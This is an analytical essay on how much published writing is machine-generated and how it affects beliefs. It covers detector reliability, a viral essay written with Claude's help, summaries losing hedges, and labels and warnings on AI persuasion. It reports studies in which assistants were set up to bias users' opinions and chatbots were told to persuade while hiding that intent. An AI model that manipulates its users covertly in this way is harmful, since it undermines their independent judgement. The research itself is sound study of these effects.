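Opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news in the same papers to contain machine text. The jump from 4.6% to 16% overstates one year's growth, because the earlier figure includes staff columnists and the later one doesn't. Russell and colleagues found almost no flagged articles by veteran columnists, but many by politicians, executives and scientists writing as guests. Use has clearly grown, though. Pangram flagged 0.1% of the three papers' opinion pieces from 2022 and 3.4% of those from 2025. Much of this writing is still partly human-written. Of the 310 guest columns in Semafor's count, 50 were flagged, but only 10 were at least 80% machine-written by Pangram's estimate.

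The 10% figure for web pages is low because many of the pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages published since its release, the software flagged more than a third.

These figures are shares of what people publish, and machine text may make up a smaller share of what they read. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3% at smaller ones. But reporters who write their own articles may still quote machine text. A small Californian paper ran an article that Pangram classed as human-written, but it quoted a statement about a grant for school grounds that appeared to be machine-written. Nearly half of press releases contain machine text, so some of it probably reaches readers through quotations, and a count of flagged articles will miss most of it.

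### Writing about AI in particular

None of these counts separates writing about AI from writing about other subjects. The nearest category is science and technology, where about one newspaper article in six contained machine text. It was also the leading topic for machine text on the three national papers' opinion pages, at 9.0% in 2025. But the category is broad, and the language model that sorted the articles by topic agreed with human judges only 77% of the time.

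Writing about AI may contain more or less machine text than other technology writing. People who write about AI probably use language models more than most people do, but their readers may be quicker to notice and object, and LessWrong restricts machine-written posts. A reasonable guess is that a substantial minority of new articles about AI contained machine text in 2025, and that more do now. That is enough to influence the debate if machine prose has the effect its critics fear, but it doesn't mean that most people get their views of AI from such prose.

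Readers can seldom tell which articles are machine-written. Russell and colleagues examined 100 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only five disclosed the use of AI. The disclosures appeared in environmental reporting, such as weather forecasts and air-quality alerts. Readers might discount the polish of an article on AGI if they knew a machine had written it, but they are unlikely to find out.

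### How far to trust the detectors

Developers build a detector by giving a program many texts by people and many by language models, from which it learns the patterns that distinguish them. No single pattern is reliable. Bestvater and colleagues found that since 2023 dashes had become about twice as frequent on recent web pages, and the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly three times as frequent, but people use both. A detector combines many such signs with subtler regularities in word choice and sentence structure. Pangram also classifies a text in segments, so it can label an article as mixed.

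A detector makes two kinds of mistake, flagging human text (a false alarm) and missing machine text. If researchers know how often each happens, they can correct a count:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate),

where the detection rate is the share of machine texts that the detector catches. The Pew study offers a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate, because its software flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021 and 2022, when hardly anyone was publishing machine-written text. Suppose it also catches 90% of machine-written pages. The true share for July 2026 is then (10 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 10.1%, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out.

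False alarms matter more where machine text is rare. A false-alarm rate of 1% could explain every flagged news article in the three national papers. But the newspaper study used a different version of Pangram's software and cites a false-alarm rate of 0.001% for news. A Pangram spokesperson told Semafor the rate was 0.01%. Both figures come from the company, but opinion pieces from 2022 provide a check. Pangram flagged only 0.1% of them, so its false-alarm rate on opinion pieces can't be much above that. If all the 2022 flags were mistakes and the same rate applied to news, the corrected ratio of opinion to news would be about 7, slightly above the study's 6.4.

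Pangram has a financial interest in these results, since it sells more software if people think machine text is common and its detector is accurate. Its staff helped write the newspaper study. Max Spero, a coauthor, cofounded the company, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram dreams of a slop-free future* (2026). Every figure in the table also depends on Pangram's software, so the counts can't independently confirm one another.

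Russell and colleagues compared Pangram with a competitor, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles. GPTZero gave the same label to 98.4% of the articles Pangram labeled human-written and 78.4% of those it labeled machine-written. If GPTZero were right every time the labels differed, and the same rates held for mixed articles, the share of newspaper articles with machine text would fall only from 9.1% to about 8.6%. The drop would be small because Pangram would have wrongly flagged about a fifth of the articles on its list but missed nearly as many others.

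An estimate of the total number of AI-written articles can be about right even if the verdict on a particular article is wrong. In November 2026, *The New York Times* published an essay against cutting off relatives over politics. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, reports that Pangram attributed more than 70% of the essay to AI, and more than 90% of several other recent articles by the same writer. The writer denies using AI for any of them.

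Several flagged articles by one person are weaker evidence than they seem, because if their natural style resembles a language model's, the detector will make the same mistake every time. Testing that person's writing from before ChatGPT existed can check for this. Russell and colleagues did so for ten reporters with at least three flagged articles each. The detector, Pangram, flagged almost none of their work from before ChatGPT but 40% of their articles from 2025, so their ordinary styles are unlikely to have caused the flags.

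Authors sometimes confirm that they used AI. The investor Stanley Druckenmiller did so for a *Wall Street Journal* column that Pangram scored as 100% AI-generated, and the paper's opinion editor defended him.

Even a correct flag doesn't show what the model contributed. Pangram also gave 100% to a *Washington Post* column by the provost of Dartmouth College, who told Semafor that he had written it from his own thinking and then had ChatGPT refine a few arguments and check the grammar. He added that detectors may be biased against non-native English speakers like him. His account and Pangram's score could both be right, because in the experiments with students' essays about self-driving cars, models asked for small changes sometimes rewrote a great deal. In a column like his, the model may have only reworded the author's evidence, or it may also have supplied some of the arguments.

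### One essay and its millions of views

Counting articles gives an unread text the same weight as one that reaches millions. On 10 February 2026, Matt Shumer, whose company sells an AI writing tool, posted *Something Big Is Happening* (2026), an essay of about 5,000 words, on X. He warned people outside the technology industry that AI was about to do to their jobs what it had already done to his. The post had 73 million views by that Thursday morning, according to *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), an interview in *New York* magazine, and later reports put the figure above 80 million. X's view counts are not always reliable, and a view doesn't mean that someone read the whole essay.

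Shumer has acknowledged that AI helped him write the essay. He told *New York* that he gave a model articles he admired, explained where he agreed and disagreed with them, and had it interview him. He spent more than an hour on the first round of questions. TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026), an unofficial summary of another interview, identifies the model as Claude and reports that Shumer then wrote a first draft himself and went back to Claude for criticism and wording. The essay is somewhere between machine-polished and machine-written, because the opinions were Shumer's but the model helped him develop and phrase them.

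### The essay's claims and the evidence for them

Shumer wrote that he no longer had to do the technical part of his job. In *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), a shorter version of the essay that *Fortune* published, he describes telling a model what app he wants, leaving for four hours and returning to find it built, tested and "usually perfect". His testimony is some evidence, since he tries every major model. But Marcus objects in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views* that it includes no data on how often such apps contain errors.

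Other evidence available at the time was mixed. Fortune (2026) described the two coding models released the week before, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, as significant leaps. In an earlier trial by the research organisation METR, quoted on the mathematics education site 3Blue1Brown, software developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, though they had expected to take 24% less time. The trial shows that programmers can misjudge how much AI helps them, which is a reason not to rely on one programmer's impression. But it involved older models, so it doesn't show that Shumer was wrong about the new ones.

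Later progress has supported Shumer on coding. Anthropic's Mythos model did well on long software tasks that spring, and coding models have improved further since, but this doesn't establish that his apps were usually perfect in February.

The original essay also cited METR's measurements of how quickly AI is improving. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of METR's researchers. Shumer reported that the horizon was doubling about every four to seven months. Marcus complains that Shumer did not mention the 50% success rate or that the tasks are about coding.

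Less than three weeks before the essay appeared, METR (2026) warned that its original tasks were mostly software and research. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to see and use a computer screen. If horizons on those tasks grew as fast as in coding, closing the gap would take five to seven doublings, or roughly two to four years. Shumer told *New York* that coding was about a year ahead of everything else, but METR's figures suggested a much longer delay for work that depends on using a screen.

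His boldest claim was that lawyers, accountants, doctors and others would soon go through what programmers had. He wrote that the people building AI expected this in one to five years, and some of them sooner. The *Fortune* version supports the claim mainly with the experience of a law firm's managing partner, who uses AI for hours every day and expects it to do most of his work before long.

Better evidence was available from GDPval, which Kahn (2026) discusses in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*. This OpenAI benchmark compares models' work with that of professionals in fields from law to manufacturing, and the models that came out before the February releases had already matched the professionals overall. Kahn still thinks Shumer's dates are too early, mainly because programmers can test code automatically, while lawyers have no such test for a contract.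 The lack of a test slows the training of models for legal work and makes their mistakes harder to catch.

Another of Kahn's objections is weaker. Kahn infers that companies might ship poor work in up to a third of cases, because the experts who graded the GDPval work agreed with one another only 71% of the time and the automated grader did slightly worse. But experts disagree most often when two pieces of work are about equally good, so a disagreement over which is better doesn't mean that either is bad.

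Shumer also repeated a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He added that AI could be capable of "massive disruption" by the end of 2026. Amodei's position makes his forecast notable, but the essay gives no evidence for the figure of one half. The five years, counted from the essay, end in early 2031. The claim about 2026 will be difficult to judge even after the year ends, because Shumer did not define massive disruption and acknowledged that the effects would take time to spread through the economy.

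### An essay surer than its author

In interviews, Shumer sounded less certain than a reader of his essay would expect. According to the essay, no work done on a computer is "safe in the medium term". TBPN Digest reports that he said in the same week that AI would not argue cases in court for years, and that law partners might thrive while junior lawyers struggled. Business Insider's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him* quotes him saying that people deserve a warning "even if there is a 20% chance of this happening".

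This fits the finding that machine-written versions of people's opinions make them seem more confident than they say they are. But someone who has just alarmed millions of people has good reasons to soften his position, and "even if" does not mean he thinks the chance is only 20%. Warnings usually leave out qualifications anyway, and the essay does include some, including advice on which jobs will take longer to automate.

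Editing for *Fortune* removed one of the strongest forecasts. The original reported that some people in the industry expected the change in less than one to five years and added, in a passage that Kahn quotes, "I think 'less' is more likely." In the shorter version, Shumer says only that he sees more disruption coming soon. Events could prove the original forecast wrong by early 2027, but almost any news about AI would satisfy the new one, so the editing changed the content as well as the tone.

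### Why the essay spread

Critics who discussed the essay's style mostly objected to features that are much older than language models. Kahn calls its tone breathless. Marcus compares it to old direct-mail advertising, with bold phrases to catch the eye. Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a group that favours new technology, replied in *Fortune* under a title that echoes the essay's. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) accept that AI can do complex work at great speed, but object to the essay's gloom and its comparison with the early weeks of COVID-19. They prefer to emphasise what AI lets ordinary people do, such as building their own apps or regaining speech after a stroke.

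Chilson and Frazier never mention that AI helped write the essay. They attribute its appeal to fear, which they say spreads quickly. If they are right, the essay was persuasive because of what it emphasised, and a clumsier version with the same comparison to COVID might have been nearly as persuasive.

Nobody can test that with the essay's history, because too much happened at once. The two new coding models had come out five days before. Shumer mentions that software companies had lost $1 trillion in market value in a week that month. The newsletter Tangle attributes the wave of panic to the essay combined with other news, and describes an Anthropic safety researcher's open resignation letter. A reader who began to expect AGI sooner that week may have been reacting to any of these events, or to trying a new model herself. Some of that change in belief would have been reasonable, since AI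 had improved.

Who wrote the essay also mattered. Shumer had spent six years building an AI company and had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex, so readers had some reason to trust his report about it. They also had reason to doubt him, because he invests in AI companies and, as Marcus recalls, had made exaggerated claims about an earlier model of his own. The same essay by an unknown student might have reached a few hundred people. On X, critics who shared the essay to attack it also helped it spread, so the view count includes people who read it only to disagree.

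People who read the same article reacted very differently. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* quotes two people at the conservative outlet *The Daily Wire*. One called the article really good, and the other mocked it as a man who sells AI tools telling everyone to buy them. No one surveyed readers before and after they read it, so there is no estimate of how many changed their minds or by how much.

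Selection is also a problem, since commentators discussed Shumer's essay because it had already succeeded. If a third of new essays about AI had machine help, and the help made no difference, about a third of viral essays would have had it too. To learn whether machine help makes success more likely, researchers would need to know how common it is among essays that did not go viral. They also cannot compare Shumer's essay with one he wrote alone, because he spent hours developing his argument with a model before he wrote the first draft.

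### Whether its success supports its thesis

Jeffrey Bilbro, who edits the online journal *Front Porch Republic*, called Shumer's essay "AI-generated word salad" from someone with a vested interest in hype. Megan McArdle of *The Washington Post* replied, according to Mediaite, that if AI-generated word salad can convince many people that AI will be hugely disruptive, readers should think it more likely that AI will be. Shumer similarly told *New York* that an essay written with AI's help and viewed millions of times was clearly good enough.

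McArdle's reply works against Bilbro's description, because a critic can't consistently dismiss the text as machine-made nonsense, complain that it is convincing the public, and deny that machines can do anything important. But the reply gives little support to Shumer's forecast. By February 2026, experiments had already shown that language models could change people's opinions, so a successful essay written with their help was not very surprising, whether or not AI was about to transform office work. For example, someone might start with a 50% estimate that AI was about to transform most office jobs, and think such an essay was 90% likely to appear if it was and 80% likely if it wasn't. Seeing the essay should then raise their estimate to about 53%.

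The essay's success is also evidence of what Shumer and Claude could do by working together for many hours, which is different from a machine replacing a writer. McArdle's argument would work equally well for an essay with the opposite message. If a model had helped someone write "AI is a fad" and 80 million people had seen it, the essay would have demonstrated what AI can do just as well, without giving anyone a reason to believe that AI is a fad.

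## Effects on writers, institutions and shared knowledge

A forecast about AI often reaches people second-hand, in a summary of an article about an interview, and language models now write some of those summaries. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied what happens when models retell a text many times, as in the game of telephone. They gave a text to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then received that version with the same instruction, and so on for 100 rounds. They ran each chain 100 times.

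One text was a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, in which the researchers tracked 26 details. About nine remained at the end, and most of the others disappeared in the first 20 rounds. The city's name always remained. About half of the hedges, such as a budget being "likely to increase", disappeared in the first retelling, and percentages and quotations disappeared soon after. The final versions were only about 50 words long, and a person asked for the important parts might have cut the hedges too.

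Ghafouri and Ferrara infer that tentative claims turn into firm ones. But the claims they tracked in this story disappeared as fast as the hedges did, so the hedges may have disappeared along with their claims. A second test measured assertiveness directly, using ten short texts that gave the same facts about artificial sweeteners and weight in wording that ranged from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". On a scale from 0 to 10, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended close to 4.4, so the most hedged texts became more assertive and the most assertive became less so.

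Retelling therefore moved the texts towards moderate confidence rather than always making them more certain. In the earlier experiments with single paraphrases, models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The sentences in those experiments came from science and medicine, where writers hedge a lot, so the same shift towards moderate confidence could explain both results.

About 200 people then read either the original sweetener texts or versions that had been retold 100 times and then put into a final form for human readers. They rated the retold versions as more credible, whether the original was hedged (4.42 against 3.78 on a scale from 1 to 7) or assertive (4.31 against 3.42). They were also one point more willing to share the retold version of the hedged text, but no more willing to use sweeteners. In a similar test with the library story, readers of the retold version answered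 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for readers of the original, but the two groups supported the project about equally.

The original sweetener texts were deliberately and strongly slanted to one side or the other, so readers may have preferred moderate wording regardless of who wrote it. Testing this would have required a group that read a moderately worded original, and no group did.

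### A forecast passed along

Suppose an AI researcher writes, "I'd say there's a 20% chance that AI can do most office jobs by 2033, but I'm mostly extrapolating from two trends." In the library story, dates outlasted percentages and hedges, so after a few retellings this might become "AI could do most office jobs by 2033, according to a researcher." Many readers of the new version will think this will probably happen by 2033, though the researcher thought it probably wouldn't.

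A colleague who thinks the chance is 90% could end up with the same sentence, because retelling also tones down confident texts. If a reader takes "could" to mean about 50%, her estimate is 30 points too high for the first forecast and 40 points too low for the second. She also can't tell that the two researchers disagree. In the sweetener test, the gap between the most and least assertive texts shrank by 87.5%. If the range of forecasts shrank by the same proportion, experts whose estimates ran from 10% to 90% would seem to differ by only 10 points. The reader's average estimate could still be about right, but she would be far too confident in it.

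This example goes well beyond the evidence. Ghafouri and Ferrara used one model and one instruction, and a model told to keep every probability might do so. Hardly any forecasts are retold 100 times. Hedges disappeared so early that one or two retellings could matter, but Ghafouri and Ferrara scored assertiveness only every ten rounds, so their results don't show how much it changes in the first few.

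### Writers and their assistants

A model can also influence authors while they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that these people were twice as likely as those who wrote without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

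Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, published two further experiments in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. When one participant typed "In my view", an AI assistant completed the sentence with an argument that the death penalty violates the American constitution. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than people who wrote alone. That is about 12 points out of 100, or roughly the effect of a nine-minute conversation with a model trying to persuade.

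Even people who accepted none of the AI assistant's autocomplete suggestions moved towards its position. They made up about 30% of those who saw suggestions, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. They had probably disagreed with the assistant more than the others did, which would make a shift towards it harder to detect.

PsyPost also reports that writing with the assistant changed people's views more than reading the same arguments in a list. This comes close to testing for distortion, but fluency may not explain the difference. A suggestion that appears mid-sentence may feel like the writer's own thought, or people may consider an argument more carefully when they have to decide whether to use it.

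The researchers tried a disclaimer like ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes, but The Transmitter reports that neither warning people beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards removed the shift. About three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, so they presumably saw nothing to correct for. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning reduced how much of an AI's bias people picked up, but in a decision task rather than a writing task.

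The assistants in these experiments were biased on purpose, and none of the reported topics concerned AI. An assistant that leans only slightly towards its maker would presumably have less effect. But small shifts matter more when many authors share an assistant. Suppose 100 authors each estimate the chance of AGI by 2040, with independent errors of about 20 percentage points. Their average will typically be off by only about 2 points, because most of the errors cancel out. If the same assistant shifts every estimate 3 points in one direction, the average also shifts by 3 points, however many authors there are.

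### Polished writing as a sign of good science

Reviewers judge scientific papers, so researchers can check whether polished writing still goes with good work. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. They used word patterns in the abstracts to identify papers written with a model's help, and a reversed readability score to measure how complex the writing was.

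Among papers without signs of AI use, those with more complex writing were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, but among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex writing were less likely to have done so. The researchers found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference.

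Complexity here means long words and sentences, so the sign of quality that stopped working was a learned style, not ease of reading. The theory of costly signals predicts only that such a sign will become uninformative, so a reversal needs another explanation. Models tend to write more complex prose than people do, so the most complex AI-assisted abstracts may come from authors who left most of the work to the model. Or reviewers, whose decisions the study used to measure quality, may have recognised machine-sounding prose and marked it down. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown what caused the pattern.

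Reviewers seem to give credit for good presentation, unlike the employers on Freelancer.com. *Certification under Cheap Generation* compares reviewers of the same paper, using 150,634 ICLR reviews. In 2024 and 2025, reviewers who scored the presentation one point higher gave an overall rating about 0.2 standard deviations higher, even when they agreed about the paper's soundness and contribution. Good presentation may have raised the rating, but a reviewer who likes a paper may also score everything about it more generously.

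### Machine-written peer reviews

Many reviewers now use language models too. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, estimates that models wrote 15,899 of the ICLR 2026 reviews entirely and contributed to more than half. Emi writes for Pangram, which also ran its detector on reviews from 2022 as a check and classified none as fully machine-written. ICLR's rules allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output.

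Abdulhai and colleagues found that the machine-written reviews gave papers slightly higher scores. Among papers that had received at least one review of each kind, the average score was 4.43 from machine-written reviews and 4.13 from human ones. ICLR papers usually get about four reviews, so replacing one human review with a machine-written one would typically raise a paper's average by less than 0.1 points, which would rarely matter except in borderline cases.

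The more important question is whether the scores distinguish good papers from bad ones. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) examined 8,015 papers that had both human and AI reviews. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score ranked the accepted one higher about 82% of the time, and the average AI score did so about 71% of the time. Using all the reviews together gave 88%. However, the scores had helped decide which papers were accepted, so these figures reflect the reviews' influence as well as their accuracy.

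Machine-written reviews also focus less on the writing. According to Abdulhai and colleagues, human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while machine-written reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility. This might suggest that good prose affects a model's assessment less than a human reviewer's.

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested whether wording affects AI reviewers when the content stays the same. They had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hedged version of each of 504 ICLR papers, instructing it to keep the evidence and scope of every claim. Six other models then reviewed both versions. All six scored the confident version higher more often than the hedged one, by a factor of 1.3 to 7.

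The effect was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the confident version higher for 40% of the papers, the hedged version higher for 6%, and the two equally for the rest. At an acceptance threshold of 4.5, 21% of the papers would have passed only with confident wording, and 2.8% only with hedged wording.

Most of this difference came from lower scores for unusually heavy hedging. The hedged versions contained about one hedge every 74 words, compared with one every 670 words in the originals. All six models scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions clearly above the originals. An author who removes the last few hedges from an ordinary paper will therefore gain little, if anything.

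A hedge can be evidence that an author has doubts, so reviewers may sometimes be right to lower a score because of one. But these reviewers had the full papers, including the results, and could judge the evidence directly. The penalty could also change what people write. Emi expects most authors to ask a language model for a review before they submit. If the model gives higher scores to papers with fewer hedges, authors may remove hedges, and published papers would sound more certain without any new evidence. The harm could be greatest in papers that forecast AI progress, because they need more hedges than most research does.

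### Dismissing sound arguments

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and reject a good argument because it looks machine-written. Emi found that ICLR papers with more machine-written text received lower scores, and suggests that their authors may have used AI to avoid careful work. But some reviewers may have marked papers down because they suspected AI, and the scores fit either explanation.

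People who publicly accuse others of using AI to write are usually right, at least about ICLR reviews. Of 58 reviews that authors said were AI-generated, Pangram's detector classified 50 as fully machine-written and only two as fully human, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. But people probably make such accusations only in blatant cases. In the earlier experiment with pairs of passages, readers without feedback were right only 55% of the time.

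Suppose a reader correctly identifies 55% of machine-written articles and 55% of human-written ones, and models wrote 30 of the 100 articles she comes across. If she dismisses every article that seems machine-written, she will reject about 48, and people will have written roughly two thirds of those. Even perfect detection would not justify her policy. Suppose models write 60% of unsound arguments and 40% of sound ones, and the two kinds are equally common. A machine-written argument then has a 40% chance of being sound, and if she dismissed every machine-written argument, she would reject 40% of the sound ones.

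People can misread the scores that AI detectors give. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS reported that 273 of the 969 papers submitted to its 2026 position paper track scored 100% on the detector Pangram. The organisers explained that a score of 100% means substantial use of AI in many parts of a paper, not that a model wrote all of it.

People who write in a second language can be at a disadvantage whether or not they use a model to fix their English. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with preliminary evidence that human reviewers rate the same abstract lower when its English seems non-native. Writers who use a model to avoid this may come under suspicion for using it. The AI reviewers had no consistent preference between native and non-native styles, so they may be fairer than people on this point.

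Kusumegi and colleagues worry that reviewers who can no longer judge a paper by its writing will rely more on the author's reputation or university. That would also hurt the debate on AI, because an unknown researcher with a good objection to a famous laboratory's forecast would have more trouble getting it considered.

### Clearer prose and wider access

Machine polishing should most help people who have good ideas but find English hard. Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that authors posted 36% to 60% more papers after they started using language models, depending on the archive. The increase was 43% to 89% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

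These figures are probably too high. Kusumegi and colleagues dated each author's first use of AI to the month their detector first flagged one of the author's papers. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, point out that this method can produce a rise in output even if AI has no effect. By definition, the month before the first flag has no flagged papers, which is more likely when an author posts few papers. Later months have no such restriction, so output appears to rise. When Renault and colleagues instead flagged papers containing ordinary words such as "data", they found as large a rise as with an AI detector.

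In a simple version of their model, where the detector flags each paper with probability p, the false increase is

p / (1 − p).

If p is 20%, unchanged output appears to rise by 25%, and if p is 40%, by 67%. This could also explain some of the difference between groups, because authors who use AI more have more of their papers flagged. Language models very likely help people who write in a second language, but these data don't show how much.

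Language models may also lead people to a wider range of sources. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who reached scientific documents through Bing opened books 26% more often, relative to people who came from Google. They also found newer and less-cited work. This comparison doesn't depend on identifying which authors used AI, so Renault and colleagues' criticism does not apply to it.

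Peer review can benefit too. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at the AI conference AAAI, where a language model reviewed the submissions in less than a day. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and reviewers preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several points, including technical accuracy, though the AI sometimes misread equations and wrote too much. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites a randomised study in which a model gave feedback on more than 20,000 human reviews but left the judgement to the reviewers. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews.

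Many of the benefits don't depend on the uses that cause the most concern. A model can correct an author's English without supplying an opinion, a verdict or a new level of confidence. In the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues on money and happiness, people who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays that resembled those of people without AI, though they had chosen how much to use it. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies of biased assistants, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. That habit may protect an author's opinion, but it can't help someone who reads a forecast after a model has removed the hedges.

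## Labels, warnings and rules for machine-written text

Labelling a text as AI-written seems to have little effect on how much it persuades readers. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with messages that GPT-4o wrote in favour of four policies Americans seldom discuss, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers corrected the factual errors and showed one message to each of 1,601 people. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it.

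The messages moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the readers who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, yet their shift in support differed by only 0.1 points from that of readers who saw no label, with a margin of error of just under 2 points. Messages with the human label moved support about 1 point more than those with the AI label, which chance could explain. The labels also had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Labels may matter more for older readers, who responded worse to the AI label than to the human one.

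The result fits two opposite views of machine prose. The arguments may have persuaded people, in which case they had no reason to care who wrote them. Or the smooth prose may have persuaded them even when they knew a machine had produced it. The label also described the model as an expert, which may have offset some distrust.

### Where labels do lower trust

In a 2024 study of labels on news headlines, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. They attributed this to people assuming that AI had done all the work. Zhang and colleagues call the effect a "Transparency Penalty", because an honest label makes even accurate text less credible.

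Disclosing AI use can also damage a writer's image. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) asked 261 Japanese readers to rate the writers of texts such as news reports, political speeches and apology letters. The researchers then highlighted some sentences, attributed them to AI, and repeated the questions. (AI had written all the texts.) Readers now thought the writers less trustworthy, competent, caring and likeable, and their ratings fell further when the stated share of AI writing was higher. Many doubted that the writer knew the subject or had checked the facts, and others thought the writer lazy. Repeating the questions straight after the disclosure may have exaggerated the drop, because it suggests to people that their answers should change.

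These findings are compatible with those of Gallegos and colleagues if labels matter most when readers have little else to judge by. A headline usually contains no evidence, so whether to believe it depends on who vouches for it, and a reader who thinks nobody does has good reason to doubt it. The policy messages gave reasons that readers could weigh without knowing the author. Nakano and colleagues asked about the author, and a reader can think less of an author without rejecting the argument. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found a similar pattern with 254 readers of very short stories. Labels barely changed how much people enjoyed a story, but people assumed that a story labelled as human-written had taken far longer to write.

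The effect of an AI label may also depend on whether readers have something to compare the text with. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people read Airbnb hosts' profiles. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Gallegos and colleagues showed each person a single message, so their participants had nothing to compare it with.

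None of these experiments used texts about AI timelines or AI risk. But if the explanation is right, a label should matter more for a statement like "I expect AGI by 2032", which depends mostly on the forecaster's judgement, than for a long article that sets out its evidence.

Labels can also change how people see unlabelled texts. When only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, even after reading how the system works. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in false claims accompanying the images. But the labels also made people doubt true claims with labelled images and believe false claims with human-made ones. Authorship labels could have the same effects in the debate on AI, including making bad arguments written by people more convincing.

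### Warnings about persuasion

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure that people know when they are talking to a chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested such a notice on 1,500 British adults in the week before the rule took effect. A chatbot argued for one of 60 policies, with instructions to persuade people with facts and to hide that it was trying to persuade them. People who saw no notice moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position, and people who saw a prominent AI label moved 13.1. At least 98% of people in every group knew that they had talked to a chatbot, so the label gave them little new information. A third group, which saw the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, moved only 6.3 points.

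A vaguer warning may work about as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a one-paragraph warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. Some participants read it before they talked to a model. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and the views of those who had read the warning moved 1.8 points less than the views of those who hadn't.

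In the second experiment, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the shift in their views by 3.2 points. A specific version, which also named the side the model would argue for, reduced it by 3.5 points. Both estimates are imprecise, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Across the two experiments, warnings reduced the shift by about 48%, with a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 60%.

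Unlike an authorship label, these warnings give people a reason to doubt what they read, because they disclose that someone may have chosen the facts to suit a conclusion. Suppose a neutral source picks six facts at random from 20 that are relevant to a policy. If 18 of the 20 favour the policy, all six will favour it about 48% of the time. If only 12 do, all six will favour it about 2% of the time. Six favourable facts from a neutral source therefore strongly suggest that nearly all the evidence is on one side. A model instructed to argue for the policy could find six in either case, so readers can't infer the overall balance from its selection. They are right to give its case less weight once they learn of the instructions.

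It is harder to say whether people gave it the right amount of weight, because Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether the warning also makes people resist accurate, balanced messages. The warning didn't detectably reduce people's general trust in AI, which is mildly reassuring, but people could trust AI as much as before and still resist a message that deserved to persuade them.

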